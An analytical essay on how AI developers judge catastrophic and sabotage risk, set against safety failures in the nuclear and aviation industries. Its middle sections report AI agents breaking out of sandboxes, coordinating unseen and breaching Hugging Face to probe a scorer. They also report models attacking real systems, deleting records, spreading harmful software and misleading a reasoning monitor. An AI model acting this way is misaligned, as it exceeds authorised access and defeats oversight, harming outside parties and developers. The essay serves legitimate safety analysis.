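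Internal documents would help show whether companies exaggerate or understate the risks. The charge of exaggeration would be stronger if executives gave much lower probabilities in private than in public, or talked about extinction mainly when a legislature was considering a bill on present harms. Evidence of understatement would include test results that a company left out of a system card, or thresholds it changed after a model had reached them. A company that thought extreme risk was only a story would have little reason to delay a profitable model or spend money on safeguards that customers cannot see, unless the publicity was worth more than the cost. Opus 4's safeguards therefore count somewhat against the charge of exaggeration.

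### The first legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These duties began in August 2025, though the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused. According to the main requirements, which METR quotes, signatories must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation resembles persuasion, a risk that OpenAI had dropped from its framework three months before the code appeared. For each of the four, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. These levels may include estimates of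 risk but need not, so a signatory can avoid giving a probability.

California passed its own law, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. It required large developers to publish a framework and follow it from January 2026. The law covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of a catastrophe, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so honest overconfidence remains legal.

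The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to act, that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law meets some of the demands in the "Right to Warn" letter, but it leaves out most other staff and does not cover warnings to the press.

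A company that breaks its own framework can be fined at most $1 million per violation. In 2025, OpenAI announced a funding round of $40 billion, 40,000 times that amount. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what counts as a violation, since many frameworks promise only what a company "may consider" or will do "as appropriate". Developers have a reason to write vague limits, because a precise limit gives prosecutors something to enforce. The designers of the RBMK had a similar reason to keep a warning about the control rods out of the operating instructions.

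## AI risk reports and the incidents of 2026

Outsiders could learn from the safety frameworks of 2023 to 2025 whether a model had crossed a threshold, but not how dangerous its developer thought it was. In a risk report, an AI developer judges how much risk its models pose and explains why. An early example, Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), considered whether Claude Opus 4 might act against its developers' intentions in ways that led to a catastrophe, and judged the risk to be very low but not negligible.

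The report was practice, and nothing depended on that verdict, because Anthropic had decided that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its policy would call for such an argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. METR still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on good faith, and it warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

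The verdicts began to matter in February 2026, when Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 was good enough at AI research to cross the threshold. Anthropic decided it was not, but admitted in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a sabotage risk report on the model.

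### The promise to pause

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old policy. Anthropic would now publish risk reports covering all its deployed models, with rules for outside review, and a roadmap of safety goals. It no longer promised to stop developing models if its safeguards were inadequate.

The employee who led the rewrite explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee accepted that Anthropic was at fault for how easily readers had got the impression that it had committed to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and also thought that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It didn't need a policy to have that freedom, and the old promise mattered because it covered the case in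 which Anthropic would prefer not to pause.

Dropping the promise could lead staff to estimate risks more honestly. If a bad verdict forces a pause, they have a strong reason to avoid reaching it, just as the cost of a sea wall gave TEPCO's managers a reason to doubt the 15.7-metre estimate. Anthropic can now publish a worse verdict and go on selling its models, so it loses less by being candid. For the same reason, a bad verdict puts less pressure on the company to reduce the risk.

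Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. The April revisions let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Under the old policy, outsiders had checked only whether the company followed its procedures.

### How Anthropic argues for "very low"

On sabotage, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) first considers how likely a model is to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Before turning to test results, it bases this judgement on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and the difficulty of producing a model that is misaligned in a coherent or subtle way. It then cites Anthropic's tests, which found no dangerous coherent goals and only limited misbehaviour in particular contexts. In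 its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic also relies on internal monitoring and security controls, and on its belief that the model could not deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence.

The argument is that sabotage could cause a catastrophe only if three things all happened: a model had a harmful aim, the tests missed it, and the monitoring missed what the model then did. If those failures were independent, the risk would be tiny even with mediocre safeguards. But a model good enough at deception could defeat both the tests and the monitoring, which would be a common-cause failure. Evidence that a model can mislead those testing or monitoring it would therefore do the most to weaken the verdict.

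| Date | Subject | Anthropic's verdict on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low, after a correction |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
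| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | No new concerns compared with Fable 5 |
| August 2026 | All models covered by the risk report | Low |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview and its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 both said that the risk had risen but kept the label "very low". Since the label had no number attached, readers could not tell whether the risk had grown by 10% or tenfold. The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body, until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. The discrepancy was probably a slip, but nothing else in the summary's wording could have shown readers which label was meant.

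In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic argued that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk the company had already rated very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies. Comparisons like this save work and are often sound, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one. Boeing made a similar argument for MCAS. According to Kroll and colleagues, the company told regulators that the software's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways.

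Six days after the Opus 5 card appeared, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5, a different configuration of the same model as Fable 5, had broken into real computer systems during a test. OpenAI had already made a similar disclosure.

### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

OpenAI measures how good its models are at breaking into computers so that it can decide what safeguards they need before release. It runs these tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off. In July 2026 it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale. The models ran as agents, which take actions on a computer by themselves, and each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access.

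About 1,200 agents found one another on a message board they had improvised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, another safety research group.

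In its technical report, OpenAI traces the attack to 8 May, when an agent in training tried and failed to reach the internet through a server that supplied agents with software. Within a week, other agents were leaving notes for each other on that server. By 26 May, some had used it to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert during one of the hacking tests. The staff on call traced it to agents that were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems, and advised that the test did not have to stop. Heavy activity continued until the server failed on 4 July. Investigators then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents began escaping through a different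 weakness in the same server.

These were near misses like those that preceded Chernobyl and the loss of Challenger, and work continued after each one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the failure to act on them. But different people had seen different warning signs. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed, or understand the significance of agents communicating. Staff elsewhere in the company had noticed the board about six weeks earlier.

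It is not clear why the staff on call let the test continue. They may have judged that the sandbox was still secure despite some odd traffic inside it. OpenAI has published nothing showing that anyone wanted to avoid delaying a release, and normalisation of deviance would explain the decision at least as well.

### "A rare and unexpected confluence"

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. The Soviet delegation in Vienna also blamed Chernobyl on a combination of unlikely events, and the same objection about rarity and independence applies to both explanations.

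The impossible tasks were fairly common. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the people who built the test had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Training had also encouraged the other two conditions. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that agents had earned rewards for getting around broken tasks by unauthorised means, and that such attempts had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also risen sharply. To its credit, OpenAI published all of these figures itself, whereas others had to contradict the Soviet designers.

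Several assumptions about containment failed together. OpenAI assumed that agents in separate sandboxes could not affect each other, but they shared a server and a password. It also assumed that blocking direct internet access was enough, but the same server had an indirect route out. Both safeguards therefore depended on one piece of software, just as both pumps had depended on a single maintenance crew. OpenAI now says that its controls must be independent of one another.

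No prior judgement by OpenAI seems to have covered this event directly. OpenAI designed its tests to inform release decisions, and it never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. The closest thing to a forecast came from outside the company, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using agents internally. METR concluded that such agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected them to become more capable of this within months.

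OpenAI's agents do not quite fit METR's definition, because staff had started them on purpose. But the forecast was right about what mattered, since the agents acted together in ways nobody had authorised and OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening.

OpenAI described agents that were looking for answers to their tasks online, but METR's later investigation found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. A developer could therefore remove every answer key from the internet and still not prevent an attack of this sort.

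### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had built the exercises, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In one exercise, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. In another, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

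Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures. It said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise, citing the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with increasingly strong hints that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic then attributed the incidents to recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue.

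This account was much more damaging to Anthropic because it blamed the recklessness of the company's own model rather than a partner's misconfigured network. Anthropic corrected itself within weeks, whereas the IAEA's advisers took six years to withdraw the charges against Chernobyl's operators.

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic published a sabotage report in February that rated the model's risk "very low but not negligible". When it wrote the report, it did not know that its files already contained one of the more serious pieces of evidence about the model. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

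| Event | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | September |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet during training | By 26 May | About 26 May, by one team | August |
| OpenAI's agents take over a server during a test | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, full extent on 5 July | August |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |

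The incidents do not refute the verdict of "very low", because it was about catastrophes and these were break-ins. Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated, hidden what they did or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. But the incidents do weaken the argument for the verdict, which relied on tests before release. Anthropic says those tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe, because it had never tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

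The incidents also include an example of common-cause failure, the kind of failure to which the argument is most vulnerable. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitoring would have caught the incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught it reliably. OpenAI likewise says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Both companies tested these systems on incidents they already understood, so the results probably overstate how well the systems would catch new ones.

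In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and Opus 5 about 30%. These results support the July claim that Opus 5 was no worse than its predecessor, but they also show that the comparison had established little about whether Opus 5 was safe.

Misconfiguration cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported its own incident on 4 August. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

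### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" in its August risk report and gave the incidents as the reason. It raised the rating because it was less certain, though The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

This follows from the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to the colliders, in which the total risk includes the chance that the safety argument is flawed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the total is about 2 in 10,000. If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 10%, the total rises to about 11 in 10,000, even though the argument itself hasn't changed. Anthropic was right to change the verdict.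 It counted doubts about its own reasoning as part of the risk, which the Brookhaven reviewers and NASA's managers had not done.

Without figures, though, nobody can say whether one step was enough. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, identifies two of the claims in the report's argument as that the misalignment Anthropic knows about will not do much harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. The first claim came with the caveat that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of the British incident. The incidents bear more directly on the second, because in January, and again with Mythos 5, the company had not known what its models were like.

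The same report revealed that contractors had held 133 million chats with Anthropic's models while the filters against help with biological weapons were switched off. Anthropic had introduced those filters with Opus 4 as part of its safeguards, and an argument that a model is safe because of them does not cover chats where they were off.

### Candour and pressure

OpenAI told the public about its part in the breach a day after working it out, but it had little choice, because its role would soon have come out anyway. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server.

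The account of May and June is better evidence of candour. In August, OpenAI disclosed that staff had seen the message board in May and that someone had advised against stopping the test on 27 June, although outsiders had no obvious way to discover either fact. It also conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Anthropic's disclosures seem to have been partly voluntary and partly a response to outside pressure. The first came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's trouble prompted the search, or at least made silence riskier. But Anthropic searched its own files, and what it found was worse than anything it had been accused of. The fourth incident came to light only because METR was about to read the records, so the prospect of outside review can evidently help an honest company discover its own problems before the review begins.

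Both companies also gave something up. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work on the family of research models except for one version, which it found and stopped on 29 July. It also ended the training of models derived from the one responsible. That model was a prototype with no customers, so OpenAI mainly lost the derived models and research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic was not slowing development in general, however. Keeping a model inside the company forgoes revenue and prevents misuse by customers, but it does not reduce the danger that METR had examined, which comes from agents that developers use themselves.

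Anthropic also says it supports a coordinated and verifiable way of pacing AI development. This is easier to support than pausing alone, because it would slow the company's rivals too.

### The terms on which METR checks

Much of the outside scrutiny in these cases came from one organisation, METR, and its access has varied a great deal:

| Subject of METR's work | What METR received | What the developer controlled |
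|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Unredacted drafts and other material | Many facts that METR could not verify |
| Agents at four companies, early 2026 | The best internal models, with their reasoning, and private information | Redactions, and the right to leave without anyone being told |
| The Hugging Face attack, July and August 2026 | Six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts | The scope, and redactions of private information |
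| Anthropic's incidents, from September 2026 | Wide access to transcripts, and to staff who may share confidential information | Any extension beyond eight weeks |

Reviews of Anthropic's documents have had some effect. METR (2026) examined the February and March versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and in May it did a similar review of the section on automated research in the February risk report. In both cases it expected Anthropic to change the public text to match what the reviewers had seen.

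None of the four companies in the study could veto the final publication, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could have withdrawn at any point, so readers cannot know whether a fifth took part, disliked the results and left. METR also admits that it held back some unflattering claims that were hard to defend or beside the point, and that it depends on good relations with the companies. This resembles the start of regulatory capture, although METR has no regulatory powers. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

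The limits on scope harmed that investigation more than the redactions did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal starting date as 26 June, but nearly everything it read was from 7 July or later. The scope also excluded the incidents in training and OpenAI's handling of the matter. METR could therefore explain in detail why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why people had let the test continue. That kind of question was central to understanding most of the disasters in the other industries.

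One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not agree. METR was more appreciative, and had worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in again. It acknowledged that this worry had influenced some drafting decisions, though not its conclusions.

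METR has since asked for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, search the training data for similar behaviour and interview staff. Its agreement with Anthropic grants several of these things and lets METR look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

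## Ways to protect a risk estimate from the organisation that needs it low

METR negotiated its access with each developer, which limited it. Older industries have tried more durable ways to keep organisations from controlling their own risk estimates. The evidence that these work is uneven, because nobody can compare the same nuclear programme with and without an independent regulator.

### A separate regulator

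Congress ended the AEC's double role by giving its regulatory work to the NRC, which came into being on 19 January 1975, and its reactor development to another agency. One way to judge the split is to compare how the two regulators handled an unwelcome result. The AEC kept its update of WASH-740 from the public for years. In 1982 contractors gave the NRC an estimate of reactor damage far above the official one, and the NRC published it. At a briefing that July, transcribed in the NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"* (1982), Robert Bernero of the research office told the commissioners that the contractors' draft had sat in the public document room so people could see it "wasn't being hidden somewhere".

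The split was only part of the reason, since Three Mile Island had made secrecy much harder to defend. The split also did not change the NRC immediately. In its first year, the agency issued the reassuring summary of the Reactor Safety Study that the AEC's leaders had wanted.

Separating regulation from promotion also fails if the regulator still depends on the industry for its knowledge. In 1996, two decades before the 737 MAX entered service, Congress took away the FAA's duty to promote aviation, but the people who understood MCAS still worked for Boeing.

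### Engineers the project manager cannot overrule

An independent technical authority is a group of engineers inside the organisation who control safety requirements but are not responsible for schedule or cost. The US Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), Sullivan told Congress that his office, which dealt with ship design and engineering, held authority over the programme's technical requirements. A manager who has to deliver a submarine on time therefore can't simply waive a requirement.

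The Navy lost 16 submarines to accidents between 1915 and 1963. It has since lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The drop is striking, though submarines also improved in other ways over those decades. SUBSAFE also has an unusually narrow purpose, to keep water out of the hull and bring the submarine back up if water gets in. An authority responsible for every danger from a general-purpose technology would have a much harder job.

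NASA studied the Navy's approach before the Columbia investigators reported. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) suggested larger roles for independent technical and safety organisations, and new forums where engineers could air differing opinions. The agency then gave its senior engineering and safety officials authority separate from the shuttle programme. In June 2006 two of them, Christopher Scolese and Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the orbiter Discovery because foam might still come off parts of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely.

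In 2006, the objection to flying the shuttle reached NASA's top officials, which was an improvement on the night before Challenger's last flight, when the engineers' objection did not. But the official who overruled the 2006 objection also needed the shuttle to fly so that NASA could finish the space station, and one safe flight doesn't show that he was right.

### Reports from people who fear punishment

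In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, and all 92 people aboard died. A United Airlines crew had nearly done the same on the same approach about six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA then invited reports of such events, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 pilots have instead sent these reports to NASA, which has no power over them, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations that people report promptly.

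A system like the Aviation Safety Reporting System helps get warnings to analysts who would otherwise never see them. It is a poor source of probabilities, because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to write them. It also can't pass on information that nobody writes down, as when the Lion Air captain's entry in the maintenance log omitted the remedy that had saved his aircraft.

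Open dissent is harder to protect, because a colleague who contradicts the official figure can't stay anonymous. NRC staff can file a formal "differing professional opinion", and managers must have it reviewed and answer it. The procedure guarantees only an answer, and its benefit is hard to measure, because when a dissenter gets a bad estimate corrected, there is no accident to count. The laws that protect AI staff also don't cover everyone who might raise a concern.

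### Liability and the Price-Anderson cap

An insurer who would have to pay for an accident has a strong reason to find out how likely it is. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 weakened that reason. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor, the government promised another $500 million, and nobody was liable for anything beyond that, even though WASH-740 had estimated that property damage could reach $7 billion.

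Suppose the chance of that worst case is either 1 in 10,000 per year or 1 in a million. An insurer liable for the whole $7 billion should expect to lose $700,000 a year at the higher probability and $7,000 at the lower, so it would pay a lot to find out which is right. With liability capped at $60 million, the expected losses fall to $6,000 and $60 a year, both less than a careful investigation of the reactor would cost.

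Congress capped liability because companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Amendments in 1975 restored some of the incentive to prevent accidents by making all reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. AI developers face a cap even without a special law, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a catastrophe would cost a hundred times a company's value, liability gives the company about a hundredth of the incentive it should have.

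### What 19,400 event reports showed

The NRC based its 1982 estimate on near misses, which happen often enough to reveal more about risk than accidents do. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling too soon. The reactor was at low power and survived. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with a reactor from the same manufacturer that had been running at nearly full power.

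The Lewis review had urged the NRC to analyse such events as they occurred, and the work began in June 1979. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) started with about 19,400 reports of events at American plants between 1969 and 1979. They chose 529 for detailed review, identified 169 as near misses and ranked 52 as significant. An event counted as a near miss if a whole safety function had failed, if several had weakened at once, or if something rare had happened, such as a total loss of outside power. Human error played a part in about 38% of the significant events.

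For each event they estimated how likely severe core damage had been, given what had already gone wrong. Suppose an inspector finds that both of a reactor's backup pumps have been broken for 30 days. If the main cooling fails on average once in ten years, there was a 0.8% chance of it failing during those 30 days, which would have left nothing to cool the core. The event counts as 0.8% of an accident. If it is the only such event in 100 reactor-years, the estimated rate is about one accident per 12,000 reactor-years.

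That is roughly sixteen times the rate from the two-pump fault tree, even when 5% of failures in the tree have a shared cause. The analyst did not need to foresee the cause, or even to know afterwards why both pumps had failed. This is the method's main advantage over a fault tree, in which a missing branch adds nothing to the total.

Minarick and Kukielka added up all the near misses and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year. The Reactor Safety Study's figure for core melt was 1 in 20,000, which is 34 to 90 times lower. A core can suffer severe damage without melting, but that can't explain so large a gap.

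Three events made up most of the total. Three Mile Island accounted for about half, and the others were the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, when a dropped light bulb cut power to many of the control room's instruments. The result was close to the raw record of American plants, which had one accident in 400 to 500 reactor-years, or 2 to 2.5 per 1,000 reactor-years.

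### The industry's answer

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the electricity companies had set up after Three Mile Island, replied within months that the estimate was thirty times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), an internal memo by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's head of research, set out INPO's reasons.

INPO had extended the count of reactor-years into 1982 without adding any near misses from after 1979, which would lower the rate regardless of how dangerous the reactors were. It had also allowed for repairs made since Three Mile Island, which is sensible in a forecast, but Minarick and Kukielka were measuring the past. INPO's stronger objections were that the event trees were too general to reflect the equipment in each plant, that some of the events were irrelevant, and that operators deserved more credit for improvising.

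Judgement did play a large part. Minarick and Kukielka assumed that operators had a 90% chance of fixing a fault if they could easily do so from the control room, and a 50% chance if they had to go to the equipment. According to the preface, the total might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. A second check of a tenth of the reports suggested that the search had caught about 83% of the near misses, so omissions had probably lowered the total a little.

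| Estimate | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 (core melt) | 1 in 20,000 |
| Minarick and Kukielka, 1982 | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 |
| The same, divided by INPO's thirty | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 6,700 |
| The contractors' revision after review, 1983 | 1 in 770 to 1 in 290 |
| Average of PRAs published by early 1983 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| Preliminary near-miss figure for 1980 and 1981 | about 1 in 4,000 |

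Minarick and Kukielka worked for Science Applications, Inc. A few years earlier, the same firm had worked for the electricity companies' research body and judged core melts to be probably twelve times rarer than the Reactor Safety Study estimated. The firm's two results, for clients with opposite interests, differ by a factor of at least 400. The Three Mile Island accident happened between them and explains much of the change, but the range is still uncomfortably wide for one contractor.

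Worried by the criticism, the firm asked a second team to examine the work. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) considered the method sound for finding and ranking dangerous events but warned against treating the total as an absolute frequency. That verdict suited the firm, which worked for both sides, but Minogue reached it too. He wrote that an estimate becomes less reliable the further it moves from observed faults towards a damaged core, because calculation gradually replaces observation. The failure rate for one important backup water system was based on only eight events.

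Minogue thought the near-miss figure and the PRAs could be reconciled if analysts left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, assuming that repairs had dealt with those kinds of event. Downer would call this disowning the accidents, but later data gave the assumption some support. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, the follow-up for 1980 and 1981, also pointed to a lower frequency, but two years were too few to settle the question. Even if events as bad as those three still happened once in 150 reactor-years, there was a 39% chance that about 70 reactors would go two years without one.

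*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the industry's risk estimates with those of the regulator, the NRC. For the ten worst events in the 1982 study, the industry's estimates averaged 11.8% of the NRC's. For ten serious safety violations since 2000, the average was 12.7%, so Lochbaum concluded that the gap had hardly narrowed.

His own numbers suggest otherwise. The first average includes Three Mile Island, where both sides put the risk at 100% because the core had melted. Without it, the industry's figures for the other nine events average about 2% of the NRC's, so the gap shrank from roughly fifty times to eight. Lochbaum also chose violations that the NRC had rated as serious, which favours cases where the agency's estimate was high. Still, none of the industry's figures for the earlier events was higher than the NRC's, whereas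 honest disagreement should sometimes produce a higher one.

The peer review of the near-miss study in 1982 and 1983 made each side publish its assumptions, although it did not produce an agreed number. The contractors lowered their estimate by about a quarter instead of thirtyfold. The review made a difference because the reviewers had read the study and several of them wanted to find it wrong. QinetiQ, by contrast, approved the Nimrod safety case without scrutinising it.

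### Probabilistic assessment adapted to AI

Several researchers have tried to bring such methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can reach or control. Assessors use the list to look for hazards, so that they consider more than the few everyone already talks about. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society, estimate its likelihood and severity, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

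Wisakanto and colleagues ask for bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact probabilities. Bands suit the poor evidence, but they leave estimates as open to pressure as the risk grids used in oil and gas. The written assumptions are the main protection, because a reviewer can at least see which one to challenge.

Another approach links probabilities to test scores. Analysts divide an attack into steps and ask experts how often an attacker would complete each step with help from an AI model that has a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. SaferAI, whose researchers scored the twelve safety frameworks, has worked on risk models of this kind for cyberattacks.

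Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups a year attempt an attack and that 10% could complete every step other than writing the harmful software. Experts estimate that a group would write the software successfully 5% of the time without AI, 15% with a model that solves half the benchmark's tasks, and 40% with one that solves them all. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.5 a year to 1.5 and then to 4. If the experts settle these percentages before anyone knows a new model's score, the developer can't adjust them afterwards to suit the result. But the method gives the same estimate for every model that solves all the tasks, and its accuracy depends on how closely the tasks resemble real attacks.

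### Numerical limits and how to get under them

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether developers should also have to keep their estimates below a numerical limit, as other industries do. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in different industries and countries range from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion, so AI regulators could not copy an accepted figure.

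A risk limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding, once it has the estimate, that the risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can use the uncertainty and subjectivity of risk estimation to get the result they want, with an "added veneer of plausibility".

An organisation can also make a risk look lower by the way it defines it. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, which regulators later replaced with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. If an AI developer had a separate limit for each type of harm, it could divide its risks into ten types, stay within every limit and still run a total risk nearly ten times the limit for one type. It could also count only the danger its model adds to what rivals' models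 already make possible. Koessler and colleagues point out that if every company does this, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

One proposal is for regulators to check developers' risk estimates themselves, or to require developers to use a variety of outside assessors. A regulator could also ask each assessor to judge only one step of a biological attack, such as acquiring the organism or releasing it. An assessor who doesn't know the others' answers can't easily steer the overall estimate.

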